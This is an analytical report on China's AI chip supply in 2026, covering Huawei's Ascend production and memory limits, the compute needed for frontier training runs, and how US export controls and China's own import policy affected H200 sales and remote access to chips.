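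If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, it could make about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. But that memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### Why faster chips are hard to make

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950. Little of that gain can come from smaller transistors, because American and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Nvidia can already fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as Huawei can, because it has access to TSMC.

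Huawei therefore has to put more silicon in each package. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, a fourfold gain needs 4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much silicon, or about 2,700 square millimetres per chip. Each added die makes assembly more likely to fail, and a failed package wastes everything in it.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It starts with phone chips, whose smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. At the 70% yield in Epoch AI's illustration, 49% of two-die stacks of phone chips would have no faulty die. With the same defect density, 800-square-millimetre dies would have a yield of 12%, and only about 1% of two-die stacks would work. Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked dies is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

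Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that China's memory makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above an outside forecast of 1.4 million. It also assumes that they use 30% of those wafers for HBM, which would be 18 times as many as in 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

This scenario depends on chip speed as much as on memory. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has given no specifications, will be eight times as fast as the 950. Each 980 would provide about four H100e, so 12 to 18 million H100e would require only 3 to 4.5 million chips. The same number of chips at the 950's speed would provide 1.5 to 2.3 million H100e.

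Wafer supply would also become a constraint again. A chip eight times as fast, with 20% denser transistors, would need as much silicon as 13 of the dies in the 950. At the yields used above, making 3 to 4.5 million such chips would take roughly 80,000 to 125,000 wafers a month, compared with 4,500 in 2026. This estimate is crude because SMIC's yields and density should both improve by then. But it is about as much as SMIC hopes to produce from all its advanced lines in the next few years, and phone makers and other chip designers would want some of that output.

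### How strong is the optimistic case?

Optimists about Chinese production base their case mainly on SMIC. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of half a million advanced wafers a month by 2030, and Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could already support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had enough HBM. That would be about 4 million H100e, or less than a fifth of Nvidia's output. So even with all the HBM it wanted, China would have been far behind in 2026, though the gap would have been much smaller than it is.

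Their forecast of what would happen without foreign memory was partly right. They wrote that Huawei would be unable to make a million chips in 2026, but it will probably make 1.5 million. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. They went wrong by dismissing slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei built half of its 2026 production around it and seems to have found plenty of buyers. It could do so again if HBM stays scarce, although its published roadmap to 2029 shows no such plan.

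Market share is a poor guide to how many chips China can make. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, describes Huawei and Cambricon as set to dominate sales of AI servers in China, and a Tom's Hardware article is headlined *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But Nvidia's sales in China had fallen to nothing by the spring of 2026, according to its chief executive. Chinese companies could supply 90% of the market even if they made very few chips, because buyers have no real alternative.

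McGuire, writing in December 2025, took the opposite view and forecast that Huawei would fall further behind:

| Huawei's AI chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1% by 2027. In his aggressive case, the share falls from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei was making. He described his aggressive figure for 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both consider it the most likely. SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of 805,000 chips three months before McGuire's analysis. McGuire attributes to it an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025,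 which is close to its forecast for 2026 for chips made with Chinese memory.

McGuire's conclusion holds despite the error, because Huawei's share of just under 4% in 2026 matches his aggressive case, and the share falls even in that case. Even his median case is generous in one respect, since he doesn't work out where the memory would come from. Two million Ascend 950s in 2027 would provide about a million H100e, a level that Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to reach with Chinese HBM until 2028. To reach it in 2027, Huawei would have to keep making large numbers of chips with slower memory or find more smuggled HBM, or CXMT's yields would have to rise much faster than they have so far.

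## How large a training run Chinese chips can support

A single training run needs far fewer chips than Huawei makes in a year. In favourable conditions, 50,000 of its Ascend 910C chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is more than Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, used to train most of the models it released in 2026. A frontier AI company needs much more compute than a single training run does, because it uses most of its compute for experiments and serving users.

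### The arithmetic of a training run

The total work that a cluster can put into a model is

training FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

The 910C performs about 0.76 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. A 90-day run lasts 7,776,000 seconds, so at 35% utilisation 50,000 chips would perform

50,000 × 0.76 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Utilisation is the uncertain term, and it reflects two kinds of loss. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data or doing work that isn't part of the model's calculations, and sometimes the run stops because something has broken. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates the two losses separately for a large Chinese cluster. It assumes that chips reach 30% of their rated speed while running, the figure Huawei reported for its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends, and estimates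 that the cluster makes progress for only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. Multiplying the two gives an overall utilisation of 12% to 22.5%, with a middle value of about 18%.

The table shows what 910Cs could do in 90 days at these rates, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Chips | 12% | 18% | 22.5% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 50,000 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
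| 200,000 | 14.2 | 21.3 | 26.6 | 41.4 |

The 35% in the first calculation is therefore optimistic. Even if nothing broke, it would require the chips to run faster than Huawei's own engineers managed on a much smaller cluster. At 18%, the same 50,000 chips would need nearly six months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can make up for low utilisation by waiting longer or adding chips, but rivals release new models during a long run, and larger clusters break down more often.

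### How much compute a frontier model takes

The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP became a shorthand for frontier training after a 2023 US executive order made it the threshold above which developers had to report their models. California and New York later used the same number in their AI laws. Epoch AI uses a moving threshold instead, counting a model as frontier if it is among the ten with the most training compute at release.

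Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in a post titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses for training and that some models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

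The disclosure is unusually good evidence, because AI companies normally keep these numbers secret. Anthropic's figure includes both pre-training and post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text. They then post-train it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

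But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions, still above 10²⁶, and uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. Nesov earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the smaller Opus 4 models too, but now thinks some of them were below 10²⁶, so the guess was probably at least three times too high for those.

Outside estimates for the largest runs are much higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest figure in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat the Astra estimate with caution, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though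 it can't see their data, so OpenAI may well have used several times as much compute as Anthropic.

Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is much lower. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. Designs of this kind, known as mixtures of experts, divide most of the network into many small parts and send each token through a few of them. The usual approximation for pre-training is

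training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion and arrives at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold in the executive order. (The formula alone gives 2.2 × 10²⁵.)

The number of 910Cs needed for a 90-day run varies accordingly:

| Training compute | Example | Chips at 35% | Chips at 18% |
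|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Kimi K3 (Cunningham's estimate) | 12,000 | 23,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | More than most 2026 Claude models | 48,000 | 94,000 |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI's estimate) | 454,000 | 884,000 |

A large Chinese company that can get the chips could carry out a run in the first two rows. A run the size of Astra's would need most or all of the 910Cs Huawei has ever made, in one place and training one model.

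These chips could all contain foreign parts, since many 910Cs have Taiwanese processor dies and Korean memory. The Ascend 950DT is a better test of domestic supply because it can use Chinese HBM. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of them would take about 49 days to pre-train a model like K3, with a range of 33 to 146 days. At that pace, they would take nearly seven months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and finishing it in 90 days would require about 113,000 chips. This is nearly half of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and many of those may be finished late. One run of this size on domestically made chips looks possible in 2027, but only if Huawei gives a single customer a large part of its supply.

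### One run and a whole programme

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese chips that can support a run of that size may still not be enough, because Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, with developers needing huge amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data.

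A final training run can be a small part of an AI company's computing work, as Anthropic's fleet shows. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 35% utilisation, this many H100s could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days. The company still kept expanding, and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It probably would not have done so if final training runs were the main use of its compute.

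OpenAI's compute is better documented, because Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) is based on electrical capacity that the company disclosed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) checked the estimate by dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by plausible rental prices, and got a similar answer. The total probably omits the machines that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add about 25%.

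OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. If the same split applied to its fleet at the end of the year, R&D had about 870,000 H100e. At 35% utilisation, these could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for 95 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI did far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs for its released models, and found the same pattern at other companies.

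The comparison with Chinese supply is much less favourable here than for a single run:

| | H100e | Share of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all uses | 1,743,000 | 100% |
| OpenAI, R&D (about half) | 870,000 | 50% |
| Huawei's 2026 output, all chips | 880,000 | 50% |
| Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM | 121,000 | 7% |
| A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs | 38,000 | 2% |

Huawei's entire 2026 output would be about enough to replace OpenAI's 2025 R&D fleet, leaving nothing for other Chinese customers. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and it planned to triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026.

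A good developer could manage with a smaller fleet than OpenAI's, though, which serves around a billion people and has room for many experiments that lead nowhere. Cunningham estimates that the final run uses a fifth or less of a programme's total compute, and calculates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support a programme the size of K3's. This is consistent with the time estimate, since five times the compute of one K3 run would take 50,000 chips about eight months.

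By the same reasoning, a programme built around a 10²⁶ run would need roughly 210,000 to 420,000 chips for much of a year. A single developer would therefore need nearly all of Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese HBM, or considerably more, before it served any users. It could save its best Ascends for the main run and use chips from other Chinese designers for experiments, fine-tuning and inference. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. But there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model on chips from several Chinese designers, whose chips differ in software, number formats and connections.

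### DeepSeek's mixed record

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek is known for getting a lot out of limited hardware, so the problem at that time was more than a lack of skill.

When DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026, it said that it had optimised the model for Ascend. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean pre-training, which needs the most compute, or any of the lighter work that comes after, and Huawei didn't specify which in its announcement.

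In a transcript of a private investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had received about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio broadly reasonable for inference. He estimates that the Huawei chips could serve 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they ran mostly the smaller version of V4, or 3 to 5 trillion if they ran only the larger one. DeepSeek's paid services handle an estimated 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the chips could plausibly handle that traffic and much of the post-training.

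The 16,000 chips could also have handled some pre-training. If all of them were 910Cs, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 18% utilisation. But they couldn't do this while serving most of DeepSeek's customers. Cunningham also thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for the later stages.

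Post-training suits Ascends better because much of it resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of the time writing trial answers, which many separate copies can do without constantly exchanging data. Updating the weights is harder because all the chips have to stay synchronized. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that updated all the parameters of the V4 models on a linked Ascend system, so weight updates do not require Nvidia chips either.

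### Meituan's trillion-parameter model

The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can support large training runs comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, Meituan called it the first trillion-parameter system trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese processors. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes it as the largest model so far to be fully trained on Chinese-made chips.

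The parameter count makes the run sound bigger than it was. LongCat-2.0 is a mixture of experts that uses about 48 billion parameters per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The approximation above gives

6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is a tenth of the executive order's threshold. If every parameter had been active for every token, the run would have taken 33 times as much compute.

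Meituan didn't name the chip, but it said that each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham infers that it used Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, or something similar, because the 910C has 128. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that others point to the 910C, citing its 64 gigabytes per die. The 910C would fit Meituan's description if Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, in which case 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 910Cs. The cluster would have about the same total speed either way, since a 910C is roughly twice as fast as a 910B.

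Cunningham's base case puts the training at about 1.7 million accelerator-days, which would take 50,000 chips about 33 days. This implies an overall utilisation of 18% to 19% if the chips were 910Bs rated at 376 trillion operations a second. The utilisation figure reflects the losses Cunningham assumed to estimate the time, because Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation, failure rate or time lost to restarts. If the run took three months, utilisation would have been below 7%.

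Meituan says it completed the run without going back to an earlier version of the model and without an unrecoverable jump in its error rate. Outsiders can't verify this, but the model exists and performs respectably. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that it beats GPT-5.5 on a software engineering test but trails it on several other tests, in some cases by a wide margin.

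LongCat-2.0 is nevertheless a large step beyond earlier attempts. The first language model reportedly trained only on Chinese hardware, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024. Blablová and Rahman (2025) noted in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei's own published runs had used only several thousand chips. Given Meituan's result, DeepSeek's earlier failure is a poor guide to what Chinese chips can do now.

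Meituan has shown that a Chinese company can train a large model on Chinese-designed chips. This is weaker evidence that China could replace those chips from its own factories, which has yet to be shown. If the chips were 910Bs or 910Cs, many of them probably contained foreign dies and memory.

### Why real performance falls short

Even a single 910C, not connected to other chips, runs slower than its rated speed. In DeepSeek's tests it reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's rated speed and get 593 trillion operations a second, about 80% of the 910C's rating. But they also report that H100s in practice reach only 700 to 750 trillion of their rated 989 trillion. If DeepSeek compared the speeds it measured on each chip, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60% of its rating.

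Software accounts for much of the shortfall. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years, and Huawei's through a newer system called CANN. Users complain that CANN is unstable, buggy and badly documented, so Huawei has sent teams to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help adapt their code. Huawei's 910C also can't natively use the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trains its models, so developers must either work at 16 bits, which is slower, or convert to another format.

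Epoch AI expects CANN to improve as more Chinese companies use it, because demanding customers find faults that Huawei can fix. Nvidia's software improved in the same way. Nvidia chips are scarce, so Chinese developers have a reason to put up with the faults in the meantime, although they still choose Nvidia when they can.

Failures matter more as a cluster grows. In most large training runs, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Engineers regularly save the model's state (a checkpoint) and restart from there after a failure. Suppose each chip causes a stoppage once every five years on average and each stoppage lasts 15 minutes. A cluster of 10,000 chips would stop five or six times a day and lose about 6% of its time. With 50,000 chips, it would stop 27 times a day and lose 28%. Using several weak chips in place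 of one strong chip therefore makes China's training runs less reliable as well as more expensive. Huawei reports that it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but doesn't say from what level.

Connections between chips are another source of delay. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network sit on different chips, and tokens have to travel between them at every layer. Nvidia's links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip in its current racks, while those in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system carry about 400. Chips with slower links spend more time waiting, which lowers utilisation even when nothing is broken.

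Cunningham estimates that these losses together make an Nvidia GB300 eight to ten times as effective as a 910C or 950DT for training, compared with three to five times for inference. On this estimate, 50,000 of these Ascend chips would do the training work of 5,000 to 6,250 GB300s.

Finally, many of China's chips are scattered among developers and cities. Blablová and Rahman calculated in July 2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations a year. Even at 18% utilisation, they could support 18 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. But dozens of developers share the chips and use much of the capacity for inference. Ten clusters of 5,000 chips in different cities can't easily do the work of one cluster of 50,000. This obstacle is easier to remove than the others, since a large company can put its next order of chips in one building, as Meituan evidently did.

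### Huawei's large linked systems

Because its chips are weaker, Huawei connects more of them with its fastest links. A group of chips connected this way can work almost like one large machine, which keeps heavy traffic off the slower network that joins the rest of the data centre.

| System | Chips | Speed of links per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 terabytes/s | about 180 |
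| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 0.4 terabytes/s | about 300 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD (Ascend 950) | 8,192 | 1.0 terabytes/s | about 4,200 |

A CloudMatrix has more rated computing power than Nvidia's rack, but it uses more than five times as many chips, spread over 16 racks. A cluster of 50,000 910Cs would contain about 130 of these systems. The SuperPoD is due at the end of 2026, and six of them would contain almost 50,000 Ascend 950s.

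A large linked group helps because data slows down sharply when it leaves the group. On Nvidia's systems, speed falls from 900 gigabytes a second per chip inside the rack to 100 outside it. If a model's experts all fit inside one large Huawei system, the messages between them never have to leave it. Many of these messages are very small (Huawei says that 96% are two bytes), so how quickly a chip can send them matters more than the capacity of the link.

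But the SuperPoD's 1.0 terabytes a second is not comparable with Nvidia's 0.9. In an NVL72 or a CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate at full speed with any other, even when all are sending data at once. Huawei can't do this with the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full system. Each chip can send 1.0 terabytes a second into this network, but data for distant chips may queue at shared links. Good software can reduce the queuing by placing the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips, so the weakness of CANN matters more here. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much traffic the whole system can handle.

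The best public evidence that linking machines into groups speeds up training comes from Meituan, which reports that using groups of up to 48 machines raised its pre-training speed by about 30%. If the same gain applied to 50,000 910Cs with a baseline utilisation of 18%, a 90-day run would grow from 5.3 × 10²⁵ to 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would still require about 45% more time or chips.

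## What domestic supply means for export controls

American export controls probably reduced the computing power China added in 2026 by between 2 and 4 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Chinese designers made only about 1.1 million H100e that year. The estimate of the loss is rough because it depends on what China would have bought without the controls. The Chinese government is also responsible for part of the loss, because it kept out most of the Nvidia H200 chips that the American government was willing to license for sale from January.

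### What a control takes away

A control stops some purchases, and the buyers then replace part of what they lost:

effect of a control = compute removed − (extra home production + extra smuggling + extra rental)

Domestic chip production and server rental abroad offset an export control only to the extent that the control causes them. Huawei would make some chips without the control, and Chinese companies would still rent some servers abroad to be near their foreign customers. Subtracting all of Huawei's output would therefore understate the control's effect.

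The compute that export controls remove is the hardest term to estimate. McGuire notes that China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The same share of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is making in 2026 would be 4.6 to 5.8 million. An estimate based on Chinese spending is similar. Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion, and half of that would buy 4.4 million H100e of Nvidia B300s at about $16,000 per H100e. The table uses 5 million. Legal imports of restricted chips were too small in 2026 to change this figure much.

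| Million H100e, 2026 | Little replacement | Heavy replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute removed | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Extra home production | 0 | 1.1 |
| Extra smuggling | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extra rental | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Effect of the controls | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The smuggling and rental figures are assumptions based on estimates for 2025. The second column is based on assumptions deliberately unfavorable to the controls, namely that Chinese companies would not have made any AI chips without the controls and that smuggling doubled in a year. Even under these assumptions, China is still almost 2 million H100e short, more than twice Huawei's output.

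Controls on memory and chipmaking tools, by contrast, directly reduce domestic production. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that SMIC could supply the dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100e, if Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei is making 880,000 H100e, so the memory controls may have cut its production by up to 3 million H100e. The true figure is probably much lower, because 5 million 910Cs would need 40 million HBM stacks, three times as many as Chinese companies bought before the controls took effect. Adding the 3 million to the table would also be wrong, because China would have wanted fewer Ascends if it had 5 million H100e of new Nvidia chips.

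### The H200 forecast

Early in 2026, Grunewald forecast that legal imports, mostly H200s, would supply about 60% of China's new compute that year. Grunewald also estimated about a 10% chance that legal imports would be close to zero.

The forecast shares do not follow from the median estimates that Grunewald gave for each source. This may not be a mistake, because a share calculated from medians can differ from one calculated from averages. Suppose home production is certain to be 1 million H100e, and imports are equally likely to be zero, 1 million or 5 million. Median imports are 1 million, or half of the median total. Average imports are 2 million, or two-thirds of the average total. The average of the three possible import shares is 44%. All three shares come from the same forecast, so the 60% is better read as "probably more than half".

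The forecast was right about the American side. On 15 January the US government replaced its presumption of denial for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) were meant to protect American buyers. An exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the country first, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them when they did.

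The rule also capped shipments to China at half the number of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States. A month earlier, McGuire had warned that China might import 3 million H200s in 2026, more computing power than its own chipmakers could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. To export that many under the cap, Nvidia would first have had to ship 6 million H200s to American customers. Nvidia had shipped only 4 million Hopper chips of all kinds outside China by October 2025, so the cap ruled out McGuire's scenario.

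The US government approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), so together they could have bought up to a million.

The Chinese government then set its own limits. In July officials told companies that they could apply to import limited numbers of H200s for training, according to The Information. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and companies were supposed to use Chinese processors first for inference. The first deliveries arrived in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't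 have enough electricity to run them.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Running them would take about 0.8 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. On the mainland, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, which fits Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 in all.

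Nvidia then stopped shipping US-licensed AI chips to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to send more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), but there is no sign yet that shipments have restarted.

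Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with a Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips. At the $25,000 to $32,000 that other customers paid for an H200 in 2024, $2.4 billion would buy only 75,000 to 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion to $19 billion. Nvidia may not have counted chips as sold while it or a distributor still owned them, or it may have booked some of the sales elsewhere or in an earlier quarter. The stockpile figure could also be wrong, since it comes from two anonymous sources.

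The table compares these quantities with Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100e. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so each H200 counts as one H100e.

| H200s | Number | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| On the mainland by November (Grunewald) | 40,000 | 5% |
| Bought with $2.4 billion | 75,000–96,000 | 9–11% |
| Chinese approvals, as reported in July | under 200,000 | under 23% |
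| Waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 68% |
| McGuire's scenario | 3 million | 341% |

Huawei's 2026 production of strictly home-made chips, which use Chinese HBM, comes to about 121,000 H100e. The Hong Kong stockpile holds five years' worth at that rate, or about a third of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, the 40,000 H200s made up about 2.5% of the compute that reached mainland China in 2026, compared with the forecast of 60%. Letting in the whole stockpile in December would have raised the share to only 29%. Grunewald had given roughly this outcome a 10% chance, and one such miss doesn't discredit a forecaster. But Chinese import policy decided the result, while most of the debate had been about American policy.

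McGuire also misjudged Beijing when he called its refusal to admit the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The American government then offered a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, but Chinese officials held back most of those too. This better fits Reuters' explanation that Beijing is reluctant to depend more on American technology.

Legal imports could still recover through sales of weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. If that means a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, each card has less than 0.3 of an H100's computing power. Three million would provide at most about 900,000 H100e, roughly a year of Huawei's output. Reuters reported the orders only in October, so many of the cards will probably arrive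 in 2027, if the Chinese government allows them in.

### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, as long as the owner was not Chinese. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap. Officials wanted to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the treatment of physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order.)

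One of the rule's two licence requirements depends on who uses the chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This requirement applies to data centres worldwide, and officials will review applications case by case. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips also needs a licence.

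"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. With H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or only about 222 of the newer B300s, roughly three racks. At 35% utilisation, 758 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a fifth of what Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. A developer would need about 50 such clusters to reach 10²⁶ operations in the same time. It couldn't simply rent 50 small clusters and connect them, because the rule adds up the compute of data centres that share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

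The other requirement depends on the destination. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence no matter who will use them, because the Commerce Department considers there to be a high risk of diversion in those countries. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

Some hypothetical shipments show how the two requirements interact:

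| Shipment | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the user? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H200s to a Malaysian company serving local banks | Yes | No |
| 500 H200s to a Japanese company serving Tencent | No | No |
| 15,000 B200s to a Japanese company serving Tencent | No | Yes |
| 100,000 H200s to an American company in Malaysia serving ByteDance | No | Yes |

The second row assumes that Tencent rents nothing else from that company's linked data centres. The third row resembles Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan, which is about 50 times the threshold.

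The rule in the last row exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos for a social media user or products for a shopper, because officials see less danger in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists online retailers and social media companies as examples of exempt users. The exemption will be hard to police, because ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems and the same chips can train language models.

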